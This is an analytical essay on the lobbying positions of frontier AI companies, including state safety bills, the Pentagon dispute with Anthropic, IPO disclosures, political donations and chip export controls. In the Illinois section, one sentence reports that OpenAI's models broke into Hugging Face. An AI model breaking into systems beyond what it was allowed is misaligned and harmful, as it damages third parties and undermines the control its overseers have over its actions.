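Suppose an analyst lists 20 yes-or-no traits that might matter, and each company has an even chance of having each trait. The probability that a given trait separates Anthropic from the other four is 2/2^5, or 1 in 16. The probability that at least one of the 20 does so by luck is 1 − (15/16)^20, or about 72%.

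Anthropic's dissent also does not show that the other companies were free of White House pressure. If that pressure were strong enough to make each of the five companies conform 80% of the time, independently of the rest, all five would conform only about 33% of the time (0.8^5). At least one would dissent in the other two-thirds of cases.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to support rules. In autumn 2025 Jack Clark, the co-founder who leads its policy work, published an essay criticising people who dismissed the dangers of AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of its regulator, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening politicians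 into passing rules that it could easily meet and start-ups could not.

SB 53 is a poor example of this, because it exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. The trade groups complained about the exemption, arguing that small developers can build dangerous models too. When Sacks repeated his charge in August 2026, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

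The charge that Anthropic supported SB 53 to raise its rivals' costs is more plausible if those rivals are as large as Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the law would "formalize practices" it already followed and create "a level playing field". But it said in the same endorsement that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had similar practices, so the law would not have raised their costs by much.

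The endorsement had little downside for Anthropic too, so it is weak evidence of conviction. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is better evidence because it put the company in open conflict with the White House.

OpenAI faced the same suspicion in August 2026, when it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Darren Kimura, who runs the software company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new costs could form a "moat" around established developers. He added that the protections might be necessary anyway. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

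### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic faced much harsher consequences over a different disagreement. In early 2026 it refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, labelled it a supply chain risk, a classification the government normally uses for opponents such as China. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

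Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March. On 27 August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI (Fortune, 2026). She called this "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

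An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

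The cost to Anthropic is hard to measure. Its executives said the label could cost billions of dollars in lost business and damage to its reputation (CGTN, 2026), but they said this during a lawsuit, when they had a strong incentive to estimate high. When the appeals court refused to suspend the label in April, it said the financial harm was "not fully clear", according to PBS.

The Pentagon agreement was small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which was running at roughly $9 billion a year at the end of 2025. The full $200 million would have been about 2% of one year's sales. The larger risk was that defence contractors would stop using Claude altogether, though they could still use it outside their Pentagon work. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue had risen more than sevenfold, to an annual rate of $65 billion, according to Kahn.

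Anthropic could not have known in February that it would do so well. Some customers may have liked it better for refusing, but few companies would provoke a dispute with the Defense Department to attract customers. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said about those two uses. It is weaker evidence about their views on regulation, because the dispute was about the terms of a contract.

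### What the other companies could see

A government that punishes one company gives the rest a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic made this argument in its San Francisco lawsuit, saying that the case affected every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Meta, told PBS that the Pentagon's actions were creating "substantial business uncertainty". The association had taken the opposite side from Anthropic on SB 53.

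The threat makes accommodation a more plausible explanation from February 2026 onwards, but it came too late to explain the positions companies took in 2025. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium and then won a Pentagon agreement in the same month that the Senate dropped it, so dissent would have looked low-risk to a competitor in the summer of 2025. That year, companies had more reason to hope for favours, such as support for data centres, than to fear punishment.

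Anthropic also made some effort to please the Trump administration. After the quarrel with Sacks, Amodei published a post that stressed how much the company had cooperated with the administration. Like OpenAI, Anthropic adjusted its tone but kept its position on state laws.

### Brussels, Sacramento and Washington

If a company tells each government what it wants to hear, its requests should differ between governments. Companies' responses to EU rules seem at first to fit this pattern. In 2025 the EU published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the full code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI and Google thus accepted detailed safety duties in Europe while asking the US government to block state AI laws.

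But the AI Act applies to these companies whether they sign the code or not. Signing is a convenient way to comply with the law, so it is weak evidence that a company wanted the law. Google had argued against strict duties for general-purpose models in 2022 and 2023, and it could sign the code in 2025 without changing its mind.

The companies that did not accept the whole code are more informative. Meta rejected it, and had also fought strict duties in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington, so it varied its position between governments less than the others did. xAI accepted the chapter on the most dangerous models but declined the ones on transparency and copyright. This is consistent with Musk's stated fear of catastrophe, but also with a wish to avoid duties about training data.

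OpenAI's letter to Newsom in August 2025 is a better test, because the company was lobbying Washington on the same subject that month. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* objected that companies could then ignore California's rules by following looser ones. This was true at least for publication, since SB 53 requires companies to publish certain safety documents, whereas the EU code requires publication only where it is necessary for particular purposes.

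In a letter to Newsom, Lehane said that California could "take the lead" in harmonising AI rules and that OpenAI might be the first to sign up to a "California Approach". Ten days later, Bloomberg Government listed OpenAI among the companies urging Washington to stop states from regulating AI at all. These positions are compatible, since a company can prefer no state law and still want the mildest one available. But the letter did not mention a preference for no state law.

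OpenAI made much the same request to the White House and to Governor Newsom. It wanted no separate duties at state level, and it warned both governments that such duties would help China. It flattered them differently: it had quoted Trump's executive order to the White House, and it praised California's economy and "democratic AI" to Newsom.

Anthropic also adapted its message. In August 2024, Amodei told Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later, Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 referred to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", a description of SB 1047 that the governor was more likely to agree with. Anthropic had complained about rigid mandates before the veto too, so this was more a change of emphasis than of opinion.

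### Two bills in Illinois

OpenAI changed its position faster in Illinois than anywhere else. In April 2026 it supported SB 3444, a bill under which a frontier developer would not have been liable if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did over $1 billion of damage. To qualify, the developer had to have published a safety plan and not acted intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on AI liability bills, calling the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported a rival bill, SB 3261.

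By mid-May OpenAI had backed away. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its policy team told the state senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had supported the bill for its other provisions and had been silent about liability (Miller 2026, *It’s just a bill*). OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, a new version of the bill that Anthropic had supported in April.

SB 315 copies most of its contents from California and New York and adds an annual audit by an independent third party. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026). *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that three technology trade groups fought the bill, arguing that there were no certified auditors or agreed standards yet.

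Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism". Since Congress would not pass a national law, OpenAI would persuade several large states to pass matching laws that together would work like one. He said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that Democratic states such as California were going to regulate anyway, and the only question was "what kind" of rules they would choose. He took the idea from the technology industry's data privacy lobbyists, who got nearly identical laws through many statehouses. Privacy campaigners mostly saw those laws as gifts to the industry.

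This is tactical support of the kind Hacker and Pierson describe, and that explanation is easier to believe because Lehane openly admitted the tactic. OpenAI's support for the state laws is therefore not good evidence that the company had become more worried about AI.

However, the strategy does not explain the audits. A company that wanted matching laws should have asked Illinois to drop the audits, the main requirement that the other laws lacked. Calvin told Politico that he had expected OpenAI to do that and was pleasantly surprised that it didn't.

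Embarrassment over SB 3444, which OpenAI's own staff were unhappy about, may partly explain the company's change of position. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees questioned Lehane about the company's political connections at a tense meeting in May, and that they had also raised concerns about some of its policy actions. The account comes from one unnamed employee, but OpenAI changed its position within weeks of the complaints.

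Companies may also have expected the audits to be easy to pass. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, said that auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. The audits Altman proposed in 2023 would have measured models against outside safety standards, which are harder to satisfy.

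Fear after an accident cannot explain why OpenAI endorsed SB 315, because OpenAI did so about two months before its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Simple accommodation of the administration also explains the endorsement poorly. OpenAI supported a stricter state law three months after the administration had shown what it could do to a company that displeased it.

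### What OpenAI kept asking for

OpenAI's requests in Illinois look like less of a change when compared with what it still refused to support. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the essentials of a state law, and warned against "policy creep" beyond them. He wanted federal experts to do the technical testing, as Kwon had in his 2024 letter against SB 1047. OpenAI has preferred a single standard and federal testing under two presidents and in dealings with at least two governors. Its position on whether companies' duties should be compulsory did change between 2025 and 2026.

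The argument about China also changed. In 2025 Lehane told both Newsom and the White House that state laws would burden only American companies. By 2026 he was presenting state laws as the foundation for an American-led global framework, though Chinese companies were no more likely to comply with Illinois law than before. He could answer that he had objected to "inconsistent standards", and that three matching laws are consistent. But if competition with China had been the decisive reason for opposing state rules, a new audit requirement in one state should have troubled him more than it did.

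Differences in what a company tells different governments are easy to over-interpret when those governments offer it different options. OpenAI could sign a code in the EU because a binding law backed it, ask for a moratorium in Washington because Congress was considering one, and choose between two bills in Illinois. Some tailoring is also part of doing policy work well, and it doesn't require anyone to say something they don't believe. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reports that the company hired a former Obama administration official to handle the Northeast and a Republican to handle the Southeast. Lehane also expects laws in Republican states to put more weight on protecting children.

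Liability is the closest example of the same issue coming before two governments. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for protection from liability. In April 2026, it supported an Illinois bill that granted such protection, and a spokesperson defended the bill's approach to reporters. In May, after criticism, OpenAI said it had never supported the liability protection. This behavior fits a company that had wanted less liability all along and stopped asking when the request became embarrassing. It fits a sincere change of mind less well, because OpenAI would have had to change its mind in about a month and would have had less reason to deny its earlier view.

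## Investors' money and political spending

OpenAI had a financial reason to want protection from liability, because a single accident could cost a developer more than any insurer would pay. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophe (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

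### How rules affect revenue

The cost of requiring approval before release is easier to predict than the cost of liability. A company earns nothing from a finished model while it waits for permission to release it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day. If a new model would have raised sales by 10%, a 60-day wait would cost about $1.1 billion in revenue.

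A rule that delayed new models would threaten Anthropic's revenue growth while the company still had to pay for computing power. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, more than its current sales of about $67 billion a year, so the company needs its revenue to keep growing.

A delay hurts more when it affects only one company, because customers can switch to a competitor. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic had submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission less than two weeks earlier. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026)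 that he expected the two sides to make up within days and fall out again six weeks later. Investors can allow for a known delay more easily than for officials' changing moods. A company in Anthropic's position could therefore have purely commercial reasons to want a law with fixed tests and deadlines.

Conflicting state laws are a smaller threat to revenue. A developer may have to prepare different documents for different states or withhold a product from one of them. But the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Such a law gives OpenAI little commercial reason to campaign for preemption. Fear of what states might pass next is a better explanation, since New York's original RAISE Act would have barred some releases altogether.

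An accident or a new law shortly before a company's public offering can lower the price of its shares. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst expects failures by AI agents to affect investors through legal liability and tighter regulation. If so, investors might welcome rules that make accidents at rival companies less likely, since an accident at one company could lead to tighter regulation of them all.

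### Funding rounds and policy changes

If a need for capital made companies ask for fewer rules, their requests should have become weaker as they raised larger sums.

| Date | Money | Policy request at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI | May: OpenAI asks for a licensing agency |
| October 2024 | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion | August: OpenAI opposes SB 1047 |
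| March 2025 | OpenAI announces a $40 billion round at $300 billion | March: OpenAI asks for relief from state laws |
| September 2025 | Anthropic announces a $13 billion round at $183 billion | September: Anthropic endorses SB 53 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic raises $65 billion at $965 billion | June: Anthropic asks for binding federal tests |
| By June 2026 | OpenAI's valuation reaches $852 billion | September: OpenAI asks for mandatory national rules |

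OpenAI followed this pattern until 2025, but in 2026 it asked for stricter rules. By then it was worth more than five times as much as in October 2024 and looked likely to go public, a plan it has since postponed. Its need for capital kept growing, so that need alone cannot explain why its requests became weaker and then stronger.

The short gaps between dates in the table are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a company raises money every six months, every date falls within three months of a funding round, and the average gap to the nearest round is about six weeks. OpenAI sent its letter against SB 1047 about six weeks before it closed its 2024 round, which is no closer than expected by chance.

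Anthropic's policy requests mostly became stronger as it raised more money. It campaigned against the moratorium on state laws in the same summer that Amodei told staff it would seek Gulf money. A sceptic could point out that it endorsed SB 53 only after announcing its $13 billion round, and asked for binding tests only after closing its $65 billion round, which Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* dates to the days before the draft prospectus. But a company that wanted to hide its policy views from investors would have kept quiet until after its public share sale, and Anthropic did not. It announced its draft filing on 1 June and called for the tests later that month. It published the prospectus in October, weeks after Amodei's essay in favour of slowing down, as PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) notes.

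Investors therefore do not always demand opposition to safety rules. They valued Anthropic above OpenAI, according to TechYes' *Anthropic has officially filed to go public* (2026), even though Anthropic had asked for rules more consistently. This does not show that they liked its policy. They may have tolerated it because sales were growing so fast, or because they doubted that Congress would act. The successful funding rounds also provide no evidence about investors who stayed away because of Anthropic's politics.

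Anthropic's need for capital is also hard to judge. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, with more cash coming in than going out in the first half of 2026. By that measure, it needed little new money when it asked for stricter rules, but it needed a great deal to meet its $800 billion of computing commitments. An analyst who chooses the measure after seeing the policy can make the commercial explanation fit either way.

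Google is a weaker comparison in 2026 than it was in 2025, when it could pay for much of its AI work from profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google has announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure.

Investors also have fewer ways to influence Anthropic than they do at most companies. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will choose a majority of the board, and the company's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. New shareholders who disliked Anthropic's policy requests could sell their shares but could not outvote the founders. Partners that supply money or computing power could still pressure the company by threatening to withhold it.

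### What the prospectus admits

Buyers of newly issued shares can sue a US company if its registration statement contains an important falsehood or leaves out an important fact, so the prospectus is in some respects more reliable than a lobbying letter. But a company runs a much greater legal risk by omitting a danger than by including an unlikely one, so its lawyers have reason to list everything. Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A danger's inclusion in the section is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks it is.

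In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic also warns that customers could delay or abandon purchases because of its dispute with the Pentagon, but says it will probably continue its political advocacy. The company therefore knew that its positions might cost it money, though it does not say in the filing how much it expected to lose.

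The prospectus also bears on Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage from its risk section in which Anthropic says the regulation it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". The passage appears to contradict the charge, but it does not settle whether Anthropic expected to gain more than it lost. A company uses its risk section to describe what could go wrong, and would hardly mention there that a law might also hurt its rivals.

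Nolan and Mowshowitz disagree about how frank the document is. Nolan finds its warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" extraordinary compared with other companies' filings. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, compared with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Both can be right. Anthropic seems to have softened its tone for investors, as it did for Newsom, while still asking for rules.

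Plans to sell shares did not stop Amodei or Musk from publicly supporting slower development. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 20 May, and Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September.

### Gifts to Trump

Companies also spend money on politics. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counted 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI issues that year, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Microsoft hired 63 of them, Meta 55 and Google 45.

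These totals show how much companies wanted influence, but not which policies they wanted. Anthropic's spending on lobbyists rose from $180,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025, the Washington Examiner reports, while it was lobbying to keep state rules. It hired firms with ties to Republicans as well as Democrats, as any company would if it needed votes from both parties.

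Donations have a clearer direction. Altman reportedly gave $1 million to the fund for Trump's 2025 inauguration. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna reportedly gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give directly to candidates. All three gave their own money rather than OpenAI's.

The accommodation and commercial explanations both predict gifts to the party in power. OpenAI wanted data centres, electricity and chips, and federal officials could make all of these easier or harder to get. If such a gift were 80% likely under accommodation and 70% likely under commercial pressure, seeing one would multiply the odds of accommodation over commercial pressure by only 8/7.

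The gifts were not much of a sacrifice either, since the $25 million was less than 0.1% of Brockman's almost $30 billion stake in OpenAI. A donor may also simply agree with the president, and an executive's politics may differ from the company's.

### Leading the Future

The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, nearly as much as Washington lobbyists earned from AI work that year. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) names Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI search company Perplexity among the super PAC's donors. According to Transformer, the Brockmans gave $25 million, and the venture firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each.

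The group wants a single national framework for AI. In 2025, it and its affiliate, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. The cryptocurrency industry had already shown that such spending could be effective. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent $200 million on the 2024 elections, and a major bill on stablecoins (digital currencies with a steady value) later became law.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had pushed for the stricter version of the RAISE Act. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress. The group supported the weaker version that became law, so it objected mainly to the stricter one. Other legislators could see from Bores's defeat that writing a similar bill might hurt their own chances of election.

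This spending fits the commercial explanation better than accommodation. The Trump administration also wanted preemption, but Leading the Future has supported Democrats, including Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, as well as Republicans. Donors who only wanted to please Trump would not have paid to elect his opponents, whereas donors who wanted a preemption law would need support in both parties. Some donors may also believe that one national standard would be better for the country, and they would spend the same way.

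OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future is disputed. Both say the company has never funded the group, though Lehane gave advice when it was starting. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message that he had four funders and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He may have been referring loosely to Brockman's money, so the message doesn't prove that the company paid. Transformer also found that the group and its affiliate became friendlier to state safety laws shortly after OpenAI did. They endorsed SB 315 and the RAISE Act, both of which another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed. The group may have been following OpenAI, or both may have seen that preemption was failing in Congress.

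### Anthropic's gift to the other side

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that runs several super PACs and has fought attempts to preempt state laws. The money came from the company itself, whereas Altman and the Brockmans gave as individuals.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Trump's inaugural fund | $1 million | Personal |
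| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million | Personal |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | Company |

The gift put Anthropic in conflict with the White House. In December 2025 Trump had signed an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI, and Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". A company trying to please the administration would be very unlikely to fund the opposing campaign. If the chance of such a gift were 5% under accommodation and 20% under the commercial explanation, the gift would multiply the odds of the commercial explanation over accommodation by four. If the gift were more likely still under the belief explanation, it would favour that explanation even more strongly.

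The gift was nevertheless a limited act of defiance. A spokesman for Public First Action said the group may use Anthropic's money only to educate the public about AI policy, not for electoral politics. The sum was about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, so the main downside was the risk of further trouble with the government. Lansing also considers Anthropic's support for safety rules good publicity.

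The two groups are closer on policy than their spending against each other suggests. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress adopted a comprehensive federal approach.

Carson also said that employees of OpenAI and Google had donated to Public First Action. The OpenAI employees' donations are a reason not to treat Brockman's as company policy, since people at OpenAI were funding both sides of the argument.

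## Whether positions on chip exports fit the China argument

Developers need advanced chips to train and run AI models, and the US government restricts sales of these chips to China. A company's position on these restrictions is better evidence of whether it feared Chinese competition than its funding rounds or donations, which mainly help to test the commercial and accommodation explanations. The position is especially useful evidence when limits on sales would cost the company money.

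### The argument and its four claims

The argument against regulation depends on four claims: that America's lead in AI is narrow, that safety rules would slow the American companies that hold it, that Chinese developers would not adopt the same rules, and that losing the lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent. If any of these is false, the argument is not a reason to reject a rule.

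Fear of China can also support regulation. In 2023 Amodei told senators that protecting the US lead would give the country room to set strict standards. In its March 2025 submission for the AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the questions showed clear malicious intent. Anthropic concluded that the government should be able to test foreign and domestic models quickly, and that developers should have to test their own models if evidence of critical risks emerged. A week later, OpenAI cited R1 as a reason to shield companies from state laws.

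### Before and after R1

Technology companies were using the China argument long before DeepSeek became famous. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces it to Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Abiri also quotes Amodei's 2023 warning that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries.

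Meta applied the argument to open models in March 2024, when it told a Commerce Department agency that restricting them would let other countries take the lead, as The Decoder reported. In November, Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) predicted that the world would settle on a common open-source standard "whether the United States engages or not", and argued that the standard should be American. Meta had an immediate reason to make this case, because Reuters had reported on 1 November that researchers linked to China's army had used a Llama model for military purposes. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee responded by calling for a bill that could have stopped American companies from releasing such models.

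After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, companies used the China argument more often and for more purposes. In August 2024, Kwon mentioned China in support of a federal framework. In March 2025, Lehane named the Chinese Communist Party in his opening paragraph and cited China to support requests on state laws, exports, copyright, energy and government purchasing. He wrote that if Chinese developers could train on any data and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

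Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek was well known. The columnist discloses having a partner who works at Anthropic, but the dates of the companies' positions support the claim, at least on state safety rules and open models.

DeepSeek's R1 did give the companies better evidence that the American lead was narrow. In March 2025 Amodei said that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of the leading American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

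### The March 2025 submissions

When the companies wrote to the White House, they were responding partly to the "diffusion rule", which the Biden administration had issued in its last days to stop China from getting chips through other countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Fortune (2025) reported that eighteen close allies could import advanced chips freely, while most other countries, including Poland and Israel, faced caps. Countries in the third tier, including China and Russia, could not buy the chips.

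OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but move many more countries into the first, which would no longer have caps. Countries would qualify if they used AI in ways that promoted their citizens' freedom and posed little risk of passing chips to China. The second tier would shrink to countries with a record of letting chips leak. Lehane supported the existing limits on China and suggested that the government could extend them to chips used for large-scale inference (running a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training a model on the results of its own attempts).

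Anthropic almost always asked for tighter limits on chip exports. It wanted to stop sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under the existing controls. The H20 was weaker than Nvidia's H100 for initial training but very good at generating text, which reinforcement learning requires in large amounts. Anthropic also objected to an exemption that let buyers in second-tier countries order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, without a review. Fifty-nine shell companies ordering just under the limit could have bought 100,000 chips. Anthropic also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before they could host large data centres.

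Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called for "balanced" controls. Google said it supported the rule's security goals but objected to its "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Google asked for no new limits on China, though it wanted a better-funded export agency that could fight smuggling.

Meta's request was about models rather than chips. According to Platformer, Meta argued that export controls on open models would let "Chinese companies like DeepSeek" set the world's standard. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention the Chinese military's use of Llama.

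*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Microsoft wanted more countries in the first tier and stronger enforcement of a requirement that the most advanced chips go only to data centres certified as secure.

| Company | Chips for China | Chips for other countries | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keep strict limits, perhaps widen them | Many more countries without caps | Data centres and customers abroad |
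| Anthropic | Add the H20 to the limits | Fewer sales without review; agreements against smuggling | Sells no chips; competes with Chinese models |
| Google | No new limit requested | Lighter burdens on cloud companies | Rents out computing power abroad |
| Microsoft | Stop Chinese firms from renting chips through small data centres | More countries without caps | Rents out computing power abroad |
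| Meta | — | — | Gives its models away worldwide |

In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student study at Georgetown University, Dinesh collected 36 comments that AI companies had sent to federal agencies. Dinesh compared the comments on the AI Action Plan with the plan the White House published in July 2025. The plan adopted many of the companies' ideas, including Meta's suggestion of a nationwide permit for data centres. Dinesh names export controls as the exception, because the plan promised tougher enforcement, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had all argued against.

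The submissions only partly support that account. Dinesh says Google called the diffusion rule "onerous", but that word does not appear in Google's passage on exports. More importantly, Google asked for better enforcement, and OpenAI wanted strict limits on China. Both companies objected to restrictions on other countries, which is a separate issue from enforcing those on China. Anthropic and Microsoft explicitly asked for stronger enforcement. The plan's promise was therefore closer to what the industry wanted than Dinesh suggests.

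### Who would have lost sales

OpenAI sells no chips, so strict limits on China do little harm to its business. The caps on other countries threatened it more, and OpenAI asked for those to be removed. Lehane recommended a "commercial growth lens" and defined the total market for American AI as the whole world except China and its few allies. Google and Microsoft also asked for relief in places where they had cloud customers to lose. Microsoft's proposal for certified data centres would have hurt Chinese firms, but also the small cloud providers that compete with Microsoft.

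These requests are still compatible with fear of China. Lehane argued for "winning diffusion", meaning that the United States should get other countries to build on American technology before China could offer its own. A country that cannot buy enough American chips may turn to Huawei, the main Chinese producer, and then to Chinese models. OpenAI also proposed conditions that would have made its offer less attractive to some customers, such as banning Huawei equipment from data centres in first-tier countries.

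The strength of this defence depends on whether Huawei could have supplied those countries. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's chips were about four years behind Nvidia's. In a filing on the diffusion rule the next month, Anthropic added that Chinese manufacturers had serious production problems and that their chips used much more power. If these claims were right, the caps would have delayed many countries' projects in 2025 without leading those countries to buy from China. But Amodei also expected the gap to close over ten or twenty years, and customers who felt mistreated might still remember it then.

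Anthropic's requests look more like fear of China, but they were not costly to the company either. Nvidia bore the loss from restricting the H20, and expected it to cut a single quarter's sales by $8 billion, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. Anthropic stood to gain, because Chinese developers with fewer chips would be weaker competitors, so a company with purely commercial motives could have written the same submission.

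Refusing Chinese customers is a better test because an AI company loses its own revenue by doing it. In July 2024 OpenAI cut off software developers in China from its models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, and Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. A loss of $300 million would have been about 3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Both companies had another reason, since customers can use a model's answers to train a competing one. Even so, Anthropic gave up existing sales, which is stronger evidence than any submission.

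Meta's conduct fits the China argument least well. Chinese developers could download its models, so each release helped them too. If Meta's reasoning was that China would have open models anyway and that it was better for the world to use American ones, it should have released more as Chinese open models improved. Fortune's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) describes a return to open models that August, with Zuckerberg stressing the battle against Chinese rivals. Meta's earlier move away from open models suggests that its commitment to openness depended on something besides China.

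### Sales to China and the Gulf

The Trump administration changed its chip export policy several times, which makes it possible to distinguish companies' fear of China from accommodation of the administration. In April 2025 it restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Anthropic praised the decision. In May it withdrew the diffusion rule, which Anthropic had asked it to strengthen. In July it said it would allow H20 sales again, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

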